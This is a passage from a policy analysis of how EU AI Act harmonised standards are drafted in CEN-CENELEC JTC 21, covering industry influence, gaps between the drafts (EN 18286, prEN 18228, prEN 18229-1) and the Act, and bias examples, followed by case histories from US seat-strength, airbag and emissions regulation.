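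Such coordination can work because experts in a working group settle the text by discussion and hear only a speaker's name and country, so seven colleagues speaking from seven countries seem to represent broad agreement. Some interviewees believed that companies also pay consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office. ETUC cannot do the same. In slides for a CEN and CENELEC event, ETUC (2026) pointed out that it does not have 34 experts, one for each national member. However, only one witness described the seven-country case, and colleagues may agree because they have seen the same technical problem.

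Companies can also influence a standard by supplying the first text. Kris Shrishak, a researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and a longtime participant in the work, said that drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on a topic such as data quality can submit it, and everyone else must then argue for changes. The company has less to change in its own practices if the final standard stays close to that policy.

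If this happens often, it would pull standards directly towards current practice. The effect on safety depends on the firm, since a policy from the most careful company might raise the standard for the others.

International standards can also serve as a starting text. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than a third of JTC 21's projects closely resembled standards from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. It could identify the editors of seven of those international standards, and six of these editors worked for companies. The clearest attempt to use such a text failed. One expert described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to have JTC 21 adopt ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission considers unsuitable for quality management under the Act. Supporters and opponents agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary. The dispute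 delayed the work by more than a year, and some interviewees suspected that large companies wanted the delay. On 14 October 2025 the working group agreed unanimously on the draft that became EN 18286.

Members complain most about the time and money that participation requires. Interviewees told the Ada Lovelace Institute that a standard takes two to five years, with AI standards closer to five, and that each one takes two to ten hours a month. JTC 21 had about 35 projects in early 2025, so following all of them would have taken 70 to 350 hours a month. The higher figure is more than two full-time jobs. Handling comments is a burden in itself. According to ETUC, the risk management draft attracted more than 1,300 comments and the quality management draft more than 1,100.

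Members who attend only occasionally achieve little. Interviewees said that someone who misses meetings loses track of the discussion and loses standing with the others. A member from a non-profit organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that just getting access to the documents had taken nine months. *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Télécom Paris, reports a similar divide based on interviews with JTC 21 experts. Those from large companies tend to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggle to find the time and money and are often frustrated.

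Union, consumer and industry representatives have all described how little of a contributor's work can end up in a standard. Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represented the trade union confederation ETUC, commented on a 60-page standard and found his suggestions in a single footnote. Chiara Giovannini of the consumer body ANEC recalled that six years of contributions to another standard changed one line. David Filip, who worked for Huawei, said that industry experts are also "lucky" to see one to three of their lines survive the editing. Civil society members of JTC 21 nevertheless told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a positive difference to the protection of fundamental rights.

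### From influence to a weaker text

Members' accounts are good evidence of who has access and whom colleagues consider influential, but they cannot show that this influence weakened a standard. Neither Corporate Europe Observatory nor the Ada Lovelace Institute traced a clause through its drafts to find out whether it had.

Giovannini gives the closest examples of a committee keeping to current practice despite evidence of harm, though both come from other fields. When a committee was setting maximum surface temperatures for household appliances, ANEC brought evidence from burns hospitals that the existing norms were unsafe. Industry representatives preferred to keep those norms, Giovannini thinks because of the cost of thicker or different materials. In another committee, drafters mainly from Europe's five dominant lift manufacturers chose a colour contrast for lift buttons that was too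 low for visually impaired people, and the Commission refused to cite that standard. These are one participant's recollections, and the Ada Lovelace Institute added in 2023 that nothing suggested this was then a problem in JTC 21.

The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* summarises a 2025 report by Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant. It says that well-resourced companies can shape standards to serve their own interests and weaken protection for others. Yeung and Shaw think the system works well for making products compatible and for setting minimum levels of health and safety, but they want the Commission to preside over the drafting where a provider's interests conflict directly with those of other people. Their argument is based on how the process is structured, so it would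 hold even if no company had yet used it to its advantage.

Members also attribute cautious drafting to the limits of their authority. Ansgar Koene of Ernst & Young, who led work on conformity assessment, told the Ada Lovelace Institute that experts "dance around" phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" because they felt they had no right to decide such questions for society. James Davenport, a professor at the University of Bath, gave the example of software that shortlists job applicants. No British or EU law specified whether the shortlist should contain equal numbers of men and women or match the proportions among the applicants, and Davenport thought it unreasonable to expect a standards committee to answer what legislators had left open. Saint-Aubin, on the trade union side, did not want standards to replace law either.

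Company pressure is only one possible reason why a draft contains process requirements and no thresholds. Gornet similarly concludes that standards bodies avoid hard choices about values by staying general, and that the main standard on trustworthy AI risks largely repeating the principles and legal duties it should make precise.

In *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, Bitkom, the German digital industry association, asked the Commission for "recourse to existing industry practices wherever possible", partly to avoid inconsistencies. Hallensleben observed that many stakeholders prefer best practice to enforceable requirements. These statements show what companies want, but a committee may have good or bad reasons for agreeing to it.

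### What industry experts contribute

The Commission defends industry's place on the committee by arguing that turning legal duties into technical specifications takes specialised skills, and that private companies will be the main users of those specifications. It also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules that govern its own expert groups, because those rules would exclude every company that provides AI systems.

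Some evidence suggests that these skills are scarce. At the plenary meeting in November 2025, Commission representatives attributed the long delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise, and the working group on datasets was still asking for more contributions. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Adam Leon Smith, a technology executive who takes part through the British standards body, describes disputes over working methods and participation. Elsewhere Smith calls JTC 21 one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, and notes that the Commission wants standards in areas where no state of the art yet exists. The committee has no established methods to copy in those areas, so it needs people who have tried to build and measure what it is standardizing.

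Filip told the Ada Lovelace Institute that a committee first has to define a quality such as robustness and then agree how to measure it. He thinks it makes sense for the law to demand a particular level only after that. He also pointed out that a machine's risk to workers can be counted in deaths and injuries, but no single metric captures the effect of an AI design feature that may protect one right and interfere with another.

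Koene said that procedural standards can help public authorities by getting providers to document their systems consistently. Authorities can then check the systems against whatever levels of accuracy or risk they have set. This is useful only if an authority does set those levels.

Natalia Giorgi of ETUC, a critic of the process, also sees some advantage in leaving technical details to standards, because including them in the law would make it even more complex. But Giorgi objects to leaving decisions about fundamental rights to standards. Several technical experts agreed that they need people with other expertise to take part. In a working group on algorithmic bias at IEEE, a US-based engineering association, Koene saw participants without computer science backgrounds propose annexes on cultural differences and on the law in different countries. Smith said that a banking standard would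 benefit from an expert on homelessness, but not necessarily from one on voting rights, which suggests that outside experts are useful when they know the people a particular system will affect.

### What start-ups find hard

Many companies that will have to follow the standards are also outsiders. For *European AI Standards* (2025), Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI applications in fields including finance, healthcare, manufacturing and defence. They ranged from start-ups to large corporations and public bodies, and included the French model developer Mistral and the German defence company Helsing. Interviewees reported unequal participation and influence in the committees, large annual costs, and overlapping rules for products already covered by other safety laws.

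The study covers organisations that expect to comply, and the researchers have interests of their own. Robert Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association and runs CertifAI, which tests AI systems. Dominik Ebel also works at CertifAI, and Linda Jäck works for the policy institute of the investment firm General Catalyst. The interviews are good evidence of what these companies find difficult, but not of how common those difficulties are among European start-ups.

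A standard can raise costs for smaller competitors even if no one on the committee intends it. During drafting, a small company has to decide whether to send someone to meetings for years or keep that person working on the product. If it stays away, it later receives a text that larger competitors helped write, perhaps with their own procedures in mind, and has to build those procedures from scratch.

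The absence of start-ups does not by itself make a standard less safe. If more start-ups had attended, they might have argued for shorter and cheaper requirements, which might have reduced protection for the public. They might also have helped remove paperwork that protects nobody. The complaints in the study are mostly about cost, overlap and time, so they give little indication of whether the drafts are too strict or too lax on safety.

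Kilian and colleagues reported that companies needed at least twelve months to put the standards into practice but would have had about six under the original timetable. *Making digital regulation work*, a summary of the same interviews on the OECD's AI website, gives six to twelve months for a single standard. The EU has since eased the problem by postponing the high-risk rules, though more for some standards than for others. A start-up that began work on EN 18286 as soon as the Commission cited it has more than thirteen months before the first obligations apply, but it may have only about eight months for the next standards and may have to introduce several at once.

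## How the AI standards compare with what the law requires

If companies have weakened the AI Act's standards, some legal duties should be narrower or vaguer in the standards than in the Act. A reader can check by comparing each clause with the article it supports. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard that some large companies wanted JTC 21 to adopt, is a good place to start because many firms were already using it while the committee drafted its own text.

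### Why the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001

In May 2024 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the Act, indicated that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the final law, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The European Commission later ruled the standard unsuitable for the quality management duties in Article 17 because the standard and the Act use "risk" in different senses and their management systems have different aims.

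ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad. A company using that definition might list a delayed launch or a lawsuit next to harm to the public. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. If a tool that ranks CVs wrongly rejects some good applicants and they never find out, the company may face little risk of complaints, but the applicants still lose their chance of the job. ISO/IEC 42001 does require organisations to assess the consequences of their AI for individuals and society, but the result is only one input to the organisation's own risk assessment. Under the Act, the purpose of assessing risk is to protect those people.

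Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286*, describe the difference in aims. All three work for BSI, the British standards body, which also sells certification. They explain that an auditor using ISO/IEC 42001 examines whether an organisation governs AI responsibly, while an auditor using EN 18286 examines whether its procedures keep each AI system in line with the Act. Their comparison of ISO/IEC 42001 with Article 17 shows several gaps:

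| Duty under Article 17 | What ISO/IEC 42001 contains |
|---|---|
| Strategy for complying with the Act | Nothing equivalent |
| Design and testing of each system | Requirements for the process, with controls that the organisation selects |
| Data management | Controls that the organisation selects |
| Monitoring after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
| Reporting serious incidents | Nothing equivalent |
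| Communication with authorities | Nothing equivalent |

BSI has a commercial reason to persuade clients that they need a second standard. But its auditors also rate the overlap between the two standards as high for management responsibility, planning, staff, documents and reviews.

If JTC 21 had adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, companies that already followed it would have had little new to do, and half the duties in the table would have had no counterpart in the standard. Large companies favoured ISO/IEC 42001, but it fell short of the law, and the Commission stopped its adoption. The standard was written for organisations worldwide and published before the Act was final, so the shortfall does not show that anyone wrote it to weaken the Act.

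JTC 21 still borrowed from ISO/IEC 42001 in the public draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025). According to notes in the draft, the clauses on management responsibility, quality policy, objectives and the correction of faults are modified versions of those in ISO/IEC 42001. JTC 21 changed the purpose of these procedures. The draft defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas the general standard on quality management defines it partly by what customers expect.

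### The Commission's review of February 2025

In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the draft harmonised standards for the Act. About a dozen officials took part, from its digital department and the Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service. They used a checklist that the Commission and CEN-CENELEC had agreed for the outside consultants who assess harmonised standards. Under that checklist:

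- requirements should be consistent with EU law, without interpreting it or repeating it unsuitably
- the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices
- tests should be reproducible and should show objectively whether a product complies
- requirements should concern the product's design and properties, and not the competence or resources of the company

The European Commission says the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. It does not say which drafts had these problems, or whether they had too little detail or too much. The review therefore supports the general complaint that the drafts were not ready, but not the narrower complaint that they were too lenient.

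Some of the checklist's demands are hard to reconcile. A committee has to interpret the law to turn "an appropriate level of accuracy" into a number. If it avoids interpretation, it will probably repeat the word "appropriate" and leave the provider a lot of choice. Some vague wording may therefore come from committees being careful to meet the Commission's criteria.

The demand for product requirements also fits Article 17 badly, because that article regulates the company. It requires procedures, resources and a clear division of responsibility among staff, so a standard for it has to consist largely of process requirements. The lack of outcome requirements is a more serious criticism of the standards on accuracy or data, where the Act sets requirements for the system itself.

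### Could an auditor fail a company?

Article 17 requires providers to have procedures for examining, testing and validating a system before, during and after development, and to decide how often to use them. The CEN-CENELEC draft repeats this duty almost word for word in clause 8.2.2 and expands it in clause 8.4. Clause 8.4 requires the provider to write test plans that suit the system's purpose and its foreseeable misuse. The plans must include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. They must also follow best practices and describe the test conditions, so that someone else can repeat the test. The provider must validate the system before selling it and keep written evidence.

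An auditor could fail a company under this clause. For example, a vendor of stadium cameras would violate it by testing without a written plan, not setting a pass mark, or validating the system only after its first use at a match.

Suppose a vendor's plan accepts one false alarm per 500 visitors. Its tests show one in 600, anyone can repeat them, and the records are complete. If most competitors manage one in 1,000, this is a poor system, yet it breaches no numerical limit in the draft. An auditor could argue that the vendor's limit does not suit a crowded stadium or does not follow best practices. But the draft does not define "best practices", so the outcome would depend on how well the auditor knows other vendors' systems and how willing the auditor is to argue. Most providers of high-risk systems will assess themselves, so no outside auditor will raise these objections.

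The draft sets fixed deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A provider has two days if the incident involves critical infrastructure, ten if someone has died, and fifteen in other cases. The committee copied the numbers that legislators had chosen, including these deadlines from Article 73 of the Act, but mostly left the choice to the provider where the Act says only "appropriate".

A clause-by-clause comparison can find omissions even in the deadlines that the draft copies from Article 73. Under that article, the outer limit runs from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident. The draft gives the number of days but not the starting point, and under its wording, providers report after they have established a causal link or consider one reasonably plausible. A provider relying on the clause alone might start counting only once its investigation had found a causal link. Article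 73 would still bind that provider, and the drafters may have corrected the clause in the final version.

In standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. Under the draft, providers "should consider" consulting interested parties about fundamental rights, once when they decide what a system is for and again when they validate it. An example calls it "essential" to consult workers about a tool for recruiting or managing them, but an example is not a requirement. Annex A recommends in detail whom to consult and how. Providers "can" also set up a process for staff to report concerns. An auditor could not fail a company for doing none of this. Article 17 does not require consultation or a reporting process either, so the draft matches the law here.

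CEN-CENELEC says EN 18286 benefits consumers by turning legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". That is accurate for the testing clause. An auditor can verify that the provider followed the process, but has little basis for judging whether the pass mark protects anyone.

### What EN 18286 leaves uncovered

The annex to the CEN-CENELEC draft lists the parts of the Act for which the standard would give a presumption of conformity. It matches clauses to every item in Article 17(1), to Article 72 on monitoring after sale, and to the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires technical documentation. It marks Article 17(2) as "not covered". That paragraph lets providers adapt their quality management to their size, but only if they keep the rigour and level of protection the Act requires. A small company that simplifies the procedures therefore gets no presumption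 that it has done so correctly.

Article 17 requires the quality management system to include the risk management system described in Article 9. The annex lists this requirement as covered only if the provider's risk management complies with Article 9, which the provider has to show by other means. The annex omits the articles on data, logging, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. For technical documentation, the presumption of conformity covers the duty to have it, but not the minimum contents that the Act lists elsewhere.

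The final standard is mainly for providers of high-risk systems, according to the scope statement published by iTeh Standards, whereas the public draft was for AI providers in general. The final version also drops the word "improvement" from the list of things the standard specifies. Article 17 does not require continual improvement, so the drafters may have removed a requirement that went beyond the law. The clause numbering also changed, judging by the list of clauses that Naderi and colleagues assessed, and the annex may differ too.

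### The draft standard on logging

The rules on logging are more concrete. Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can later identify risks, monitor the system and notice important changes to it. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1, turns this into product requirements, under which the system itself must be able to record events automatically throughout its life.

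For systems that recognise people at a distance, the Act requires the log to record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. The draft has a separate clause for each. An inspector could open a stadium system's log, look for last Saturday's start time and fail the system if it was missing, even if the vendor had a well-written procedure.

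The draft also adds detail that Article 12 lacks. Providers must use a table that links types of danger to extra requirements to work out how closely someone should be able to reconstruct what the system did. For example, if the harm could be irreversible, they must keep the logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. Suppose a university uses AI to select students, and a rejected applicant learns of an error two years later. A provider that kept the logs only for the Act's general minimum of six months might have deleted the evidence. Under the draft, the provider would have to keep the logs for longer if it had recognised that a wrongful rejection could do irreversible harm.

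The provider carries out its own risk management, which includes recognising that danger. If it overlooks the rejected applicant, the stricter rule does not apply. A poor risk assessment can therefore make even a precise logging standard less effective.

The drafts also show that the problem of fit persisted after the 2025 review. In October 2025, prEN 18229-1 was supposed to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. The May 2026 version covers only logging and related documentation. The risk management draft from the same month still cites it under the old, broader title, so a provider following that citation for the rules on human oversight would not find them. These mismatches seem to result more from hurried, parallel drafting than from anyone's commercial interest.

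### When a firm completes every step and the system still discriminates

Bias is the clearest example of what a process requirement can miss. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply for jobs through a CV-ranking tool, which shortlists 200 of the men and 120 of the women. The provider has trained its staff and documented how it acquired, labelled and stored its data, as the draft of EN 18286 requires. Its test plan says the tool passes if women are at least half as likely as men to be shortlisted. They are 60 per cent as likely, so the tool passes, and the provider files the results. The provider has completed the steps even though its tool is much less likely to shortlist women than equally qualified men.

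An outcome requirement could prevent this. Since 1978, American agencies have, as a rule of thumb, treated a selection rate below four-fifths of another group's as a sign of possible discrimination. The tool would fail a standard with that limit, which would require it to shortlist at least 160 women for every 200 men.

Following EN 18286 would not make the tool lawful. Bias in data falls under Article 10, for which JTC 21 is drafting separate standards, and equality law applies whatever the AI standards contain. The provider might also discover the problem later, because the draft requires it to actively monitor the tool after sale, correct faults and report serious incidents, which include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. But a provider that never compares the results for men and women may not notice that it has anything to correct or report.

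A fixed outcome limit can also wrongly fail a tool that gives equally qualified men and women the same chance. Suppose that 400 of the men but only 200 of the women hold a licence needed for the job. A second tool shortlists 80 per cent of licensed applicants and 10 per cent of the others, whatever their sex. It selects 380 men and 240 women. The women's rate is 63 per cent of the men's, so this tool also fails the four-fifths limit. To pass, it would have to shortlist 64 more women or reduce the number of men.

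A committee could instead compare only suitable applicants. That test would fail the first tool and pass the second, but it would need a reliable way to tell who is suitable. A licence is easy to check, but many employers would judge suitability by their past hiring decisions, which may be biased. Choosing the measure involves deciding what equality requires, and Davenport thought a standards committee should not have to make that decision.

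### Who decides what risk is acceptable?

The draft standard for Article 9, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026), leaves a similar decision to the provider. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It includes a process for setting and updating the criteria, and has annexes on the evidence for them and on fundamental rights. Germany's standards body, DIN, was inviting comments on the draft until 11 November 2026 (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026).

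CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* defines acceptable risk as the level accepted in a given context, "based on the current values of society". In practice the provider has to judge what those values are, although it also pays for any further reduction in risk. The Act allows this because Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable" without specifying who should judge.

The draft's own definitions partly support Giorgi of ETUC's objection to settling fundamental rights through standards. These rights fit awkwardly into risk management, which takes much of its vocabulary from machinery and medical devices, and a risk standard for medical devices has already conflicted with EU law. But interfering with a right need not cause any damage. Covert surveillance, for instance, can violate people's privacy even if they never learn of it. The draft also recognises "absolute"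 rights, which nobody may limit under any circumstances, so no error rate is low enough to make violating one acceptable. Other rights allow interference under legal conditions, and a court will usually ask whether the interference had a legal basis and a good enough reason. A provider cannot establish either by showing that it interferes with only one person in 10,000.

The case against fixed limits is that these standards apply to very different uses. If the committee allowed one serious error per 1,000 decisions, stewards at a stadium with 40,000 visitors might stop 40 fans and release them after checking their tickets. In software that ranks 40,000 emergency calls by urgency, the same error rate could leave 40 seriously ill people waiting too long for an ambulance. A single limit might therefore be needlessly expensive for the stadium or loose enough to lead to deaths elsewhere.

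This is a good argument against one limit for all high-risk AI, but a weak one against limits for particular uses. A committee could write a separate standard for stadium cameras, with a maximum false alarm rate and a required test. The Commission's request allows defined levels where they are justified, and JTC 21's programme includes methods for evaluating the accuracy of computer vision and language systems. Once there is a common method of measurement, legislators or a public authority could set the level for each use. Engineers could then contribute what they know about measurement without deciding how much error other people must accept. For absolute rights, the law would have to prohibit the interference itself.

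The risk management draft gives providers some help with these judgements. For example, it counts people under 18 and people who depend on a system's decisions for their livelihood as vulnerable groups. A provider that ignored both groups would find it harder to defend its criteria as objective. But two careful providers could still follow the same process and accept quite different risks.

### Tracing a clause to its author

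Comparing successive drafts can show what changed, but rarely why. In October 2025, the draft of EN 18286 used a definition of harm from the working draft on risk management that included damage to property and the environment. In the May 2026 risk management draft, such damage counts only if it can lead to harm to people's health or interference with their rights. The earlier definition of severity also included a note on fundamental rights, which listed what providers should consider: how many people were affected, whether the harm could be undone and whether children were at risk. The definition in the May draft does not include that note.

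A company might have wanted either change, because both could reduce what a provider has to consider, but there are also innocent explanations. The narrower definition of harm is closer to the law, since Article 9 concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The drafters may have moved the advice on severity to another clause or to the annex on fundamental rights. According to ETUC, the committee finished a draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry, with a revised scope awaiting approval, so its officials could have prompted either change.

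The words "should consider" in the clause on consultation could have come from a large company avoiding a duty, a small one worried about the cost, or a lawyer who pointed out that Article 17 contains no such duty. The experts' contributions, the comments on each draft and the minutes might show which, but CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the bodies that take part. The editor of the quality management draft worked for Microsoft, but this is weak evidence of where the wording came from, because an editor also writes down what other people have agreed.

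## Case histories from car safety and emissions

The AI standards are too new to have had much effect, but car regulation has a long public record. American regulators publish their proposals, the carmakers' objections and their own reasons for going ahead or giving up, and researchers can compare the results with decades of crash data. The rules in this section came from governments or independent testing bodies, not from private committees like JTC 21. Industry influenced the rules through comments, lobbying, lawsuits and documents that regulators borrowed.

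### A seat test that ordinary seats already passed

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 gave the government until the end of January 1967 to issue its first safety standards, based on existing ones. New and revised standards were due a year later. With so little time, officials had to use existing standards, many of which came from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), a professional body in which carmakers' own engineers did much of the committee work.

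One of the first standards was Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 207 (FMVSS 207), on the strength of seats. It mostly copied a practice that SAE had recommended in November 1963, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Seating Systems* (2024), by the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

In the test, a machine pushes backwards on the top bar of the seat back's frame. The seat passes if it withstands a torque, or turning force, of 373 newton-metres about a point near the sitter's hip. Torque is force multiplied by distance, so if the bar is half a metre above that point, the machine must push with 746 newtons, roughly the weight of a 76-kilogram adult. A real crash is much harsher. If a collision from behind changes a car's speed by 40 km/h in a tenth of a second, the seat has to push the occupant forward with an average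 of about eleven times their weight, though this force acts lower on the seat back than the test force does.

SAE's original figure was 480 newton-metres, measured about a lower point on the seat. The government did not explain why it chose a different figure and reference point. The same push produces more torque about a lower point, so the government's smaller figure does not necessarily mean a weaker seat. SAE changed its own figure to match the government's in 1968, and neither has changed since.

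Derwyn Severy, who ran crash tests at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought the legal minimum far too low. In 1969 he recommended a requirement of 11,300 newton-metres, about thirty times that minimum, and a limit of 10 degrees on how far the seat back could tilt. In 1976 he reported on laboratory tests of seats from large and small cars, American and foreign, some new and some thirty years old. Their strengths were "remarkably alike" and substantially exceeded the legal requirement, but in anything more than a light impact the seats bent too far or came apart.

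FMVSS 207 was therefore weaker than existing practice almost from the start, so it gave carmakers no reason to build stronger seats. It is also an outcome requirement, with a numerical threshold and a test that anyone can repeat. Critics of the AI drafts often ask for requirements of this kind, but they have little effect if every product on the market already meets them.

A separate rule on head restraints soon mattered more. It requires both the restraint and the seat back to withstand a push of 890 newtons near the top of the restraint. In 1968, that amounted to a torque of 565 newton-metres. In 2004, NHTSA adopted a taller minimum height for restraints, which raised the torque to 654 newton-metres. NHTSA had already found that seats could withstand well over that, so manufacturers did not have to strengthen them.

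### Fifty years of attempts to revise the rule

In February 1974 Carl Nash of the Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, petitioned for a crash test with a dummy in the seat. NHTSA proposed one the following month. It also paid for experiments at the University of New Mexico, where researchers used human cadavers to compare rigid seats with seats that yield. Without a head restraint, the rigid seats produced more whiplash in low-speed impacts. They also worsened "ramping", in which the occupant slides up the seat back. The researchers could not tell which seat was safer overall. In 1978 NHTSA listed the proposal as a low priority and asked for comments on dropping it. It received none and dropped the proposal in 1979.

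Two engineers, Kenneth Saczalski and Alan Cantor, reopened the matter in 1989. Saczalski asked for a minimum of 6,330 newton-metres, 17 times the existing one. Most carmakers opposed any new requirement for stiffer seats. General Motors argued from its own crash data that the benefits would be very limited. Ford cited a study according to which rigid seats would probably make injuries worse, because a yielding seat absorbs energy as it bends. Mercedes-Benz, which had designed its seats to keep the front occupants from being thrown into the people behind, supported a stricter rule.

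Transport Canada sent the regulator 23 case studies of rear impacts in which seat backs had failed. In 11, someone was thrown out of the seat or the car. The cases showed that such failures happen and can be serious, but they could not show how often seat backs fail, because every case involved a failure. A study for the regulator found that severe crashes made up about 5 per cent of rear impacts and that existing seats gave reasonable protection.

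NHTSA spent the next decade on tests and computer models. In 2004 it ended the project because it could not establish that stronger seats were needed or rule out that they would cause more neck injuries. It did not conclude that the old limit was adequate, and it promised more research.

In 2021, Congress gave the regulator two years to publish an advance notice, an early document that asks for evidence before any rule is proposed. The regulator published it in July 2024, about eight months late. CBS News quoted Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, who complained of "decades of neglect" in the safety requirements for rear seats.

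The law required a final rule only if NHTSA found that one would meet the Safety Act's conditions. NHTSA could therefore tell Congress in its *Rulemaking Status Report* (2024) that the seat mandate was complete, although the strength limit had not changed. In November 2025 ten senators complained, in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2025), that there had been no further public progress. NHTSA amended the standard in June 2026, but *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards No. 207; Seating Systems* (2026) only removes obsolete wording about school buses and leaves the strength test the same as in 1967.

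### Did the low limit make cars less safe?

Seats improved despite the low legal minimum. One common design had an average strength of 1,970 newton-metres in cars from the 1990s and 2,360 in cars from the 2000s, the latter more than six times the minimum. NHTSA acknowledges that such a low limit leaves manufacturers free to try new designs. In 1998, for example, Volvo introduced a seat that first moves backwards with the occupant and then absorbs energy as it tilts. Volvo reports that the seat reduced soft-tissue neck injuries by 21 to 47 per cent compared with its earlier seats.

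The regulator's doubts about stiffer seats also have some basis. About 1 per cent of people in rear impacts bad enough for a car to be towed away suffer a serious or worse injury, or roughly 3,800 people a year. Whiplash is far more common, with about 160,000 cases a year when milder crashes are included, according to NHTSA, though it warns that this estimate relies on crash data from the 1980s. A seat that prevented some of the severe injuries but caused slightly more whiplash might do more harm than good, depending on how one weighs the two kinds of injury.

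The evidence that stiff seats are harmful is weaker than the carmakers suggested. A 1997 study by Priya Prasad and colleagues found more injuries in pickup trucks, whose seats cannot tilt far because the wall of the cab is just behind them. But many of those trucks may have had no head restraints, which would also explain the injuries. Most of the early laboratory tests also used dummies designed for frontal crashes, which moved unrealistically when hit from behind.

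Saczalski reconstructed a crash that had killed an infant in the back of a minivan. The front seat collapsed, and the child dummy's head injury score was 3,192, against a limit of 390. With a stronger seat from a convertible, the score fell to 36. This shows that a carmaker was already selling a seat that could have prevented the death. NHTSA objected that the experiment covered only one vehicle, two seat designs and one child seat. It also noted that convertible seats are unusually strong because the seat belt is attached to them.

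The case shows that a standard borrowed from industry can start below current practice and stay there for nearly sixty years. The case does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because nobody has shown that carmakers' opposition, rather than scientific doubt or limited staff, stopped the revision. NHTSA is slow even when Congress orders it to act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process*, Congress ordered 22 rules between 2012 and 2015, and by 2022 NHTSA had issued six, all late.

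A low legal minimum can also make it harder for people injured in a crash to win a lawsuit. In 1998 a petitioner named Hogan asked the regulator to suspend FMVSS 207 until it could be improved, because carmakers were citing their compliance with it to defend themselves against such suits. Compliance can help persuade a jury, although American law does not treat it as a complete defence.

### Rules that required technology nobody had finished

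The first set of standards required seat belts, under FMVSS 208, and nobody objected. But around 1970 only 20 to 30 per cent of occupants used lap belts, and at most 5 per cent used a lap belt with a shoulder strap. The regulator therefore decided to require "passive" protection, which works without the occupant doing anything. In practice this meant airbags, which were still under development.

Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and a group of importers sued, arguing that the Safety Act allowed only standards that carmakers could meet with devices ready to install. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972). The judges pointed out that the carmakers' association had asked Congress to tie the standards to the industry's own pace of innovation, and that a House committee had refused. The court reasoned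 that if the regulator could require only existing devices, safety would improve only when manufacturers chose to improve it, which was the situation the Act was meant to end.

The court ruled that the regulator could not demand the impossible or put a manufacturer out of business, but could make companies spend more on safety research than they otherwise would. The regulator could postpone the deadline if the technology needed more time. The court also told it to reconsider how the rule applied to convertibles, which could hardly pass a rollover test.

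The carmakers nevertheless won the delay they wanted, because the test dummy was too loosely specified. The regulator had again borrowed an SAE document, this time a specification for dummies. It allowed the neck to be anywhere from very stiff to very flexible, which changed the forces measured on the head. Two laboratories could therefore follow the specification, crash identical cars and get different results. An SAE subcommittee had warned that the document could serve only "as a guide rather than as a rigid set of specifications". The regulator knew about these problems but considered the document the most complete specification available.

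The Sixth Circuit held that a regulator can require a manufacturer to invent a safety device, but not to invent the instrument for measuring it as well. The court postponed the passive protection requirement until a reasonable time after the regulator had specified a better test dummy. Judge William Miller dissented in part and predicted that the decision would delay a promising safety device indefinitely. He argued that Congress had required the safety standard to be objective, but had not required the testing device to be finished when the standard was issued.

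The disagreement matters for AI, where methods of measurement are often missing. David Filip's advice to agree on how to measure something before setting the required level is close to the majority's position. This order is fair to the companies that have to comply, but it lets a gap in measurement delay a safety requirement for years. If companies have most of the measuring expertise, they have little reason to close that gap quickly.

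The regulator had originally wanted airbags by January 1972, but after several changes of policy and a Supreme Court case, automatic protection only began to reach all new cars in the late 1980s, as either airbags or self-fastening belts. Congress then made frontal airbags compulsory from the late 1990s. The regulator estimates that they had saved about 50,000 lives by 2017. Early airbags also killed more than 290 people in crashes that would otherwise have been minor, many of them children sitting too close. In the 1972 case, carmakers had raised the danger to people who were out of position, and the judges had been optimistic that developers would solve it. The carmakers were right about the danger, although they also argued against having any such rule.

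### The 90 per cent cut in exhaust emissions

Congress wrote emission limits into the Clean Air Act of 1970 itself, basing them on what legislators thought public health required. By the 1975 model year, new cars had to emit 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel than 1970 models were allowed to, with a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. When the law passed, no carmaker had a production car that could meet the limits.

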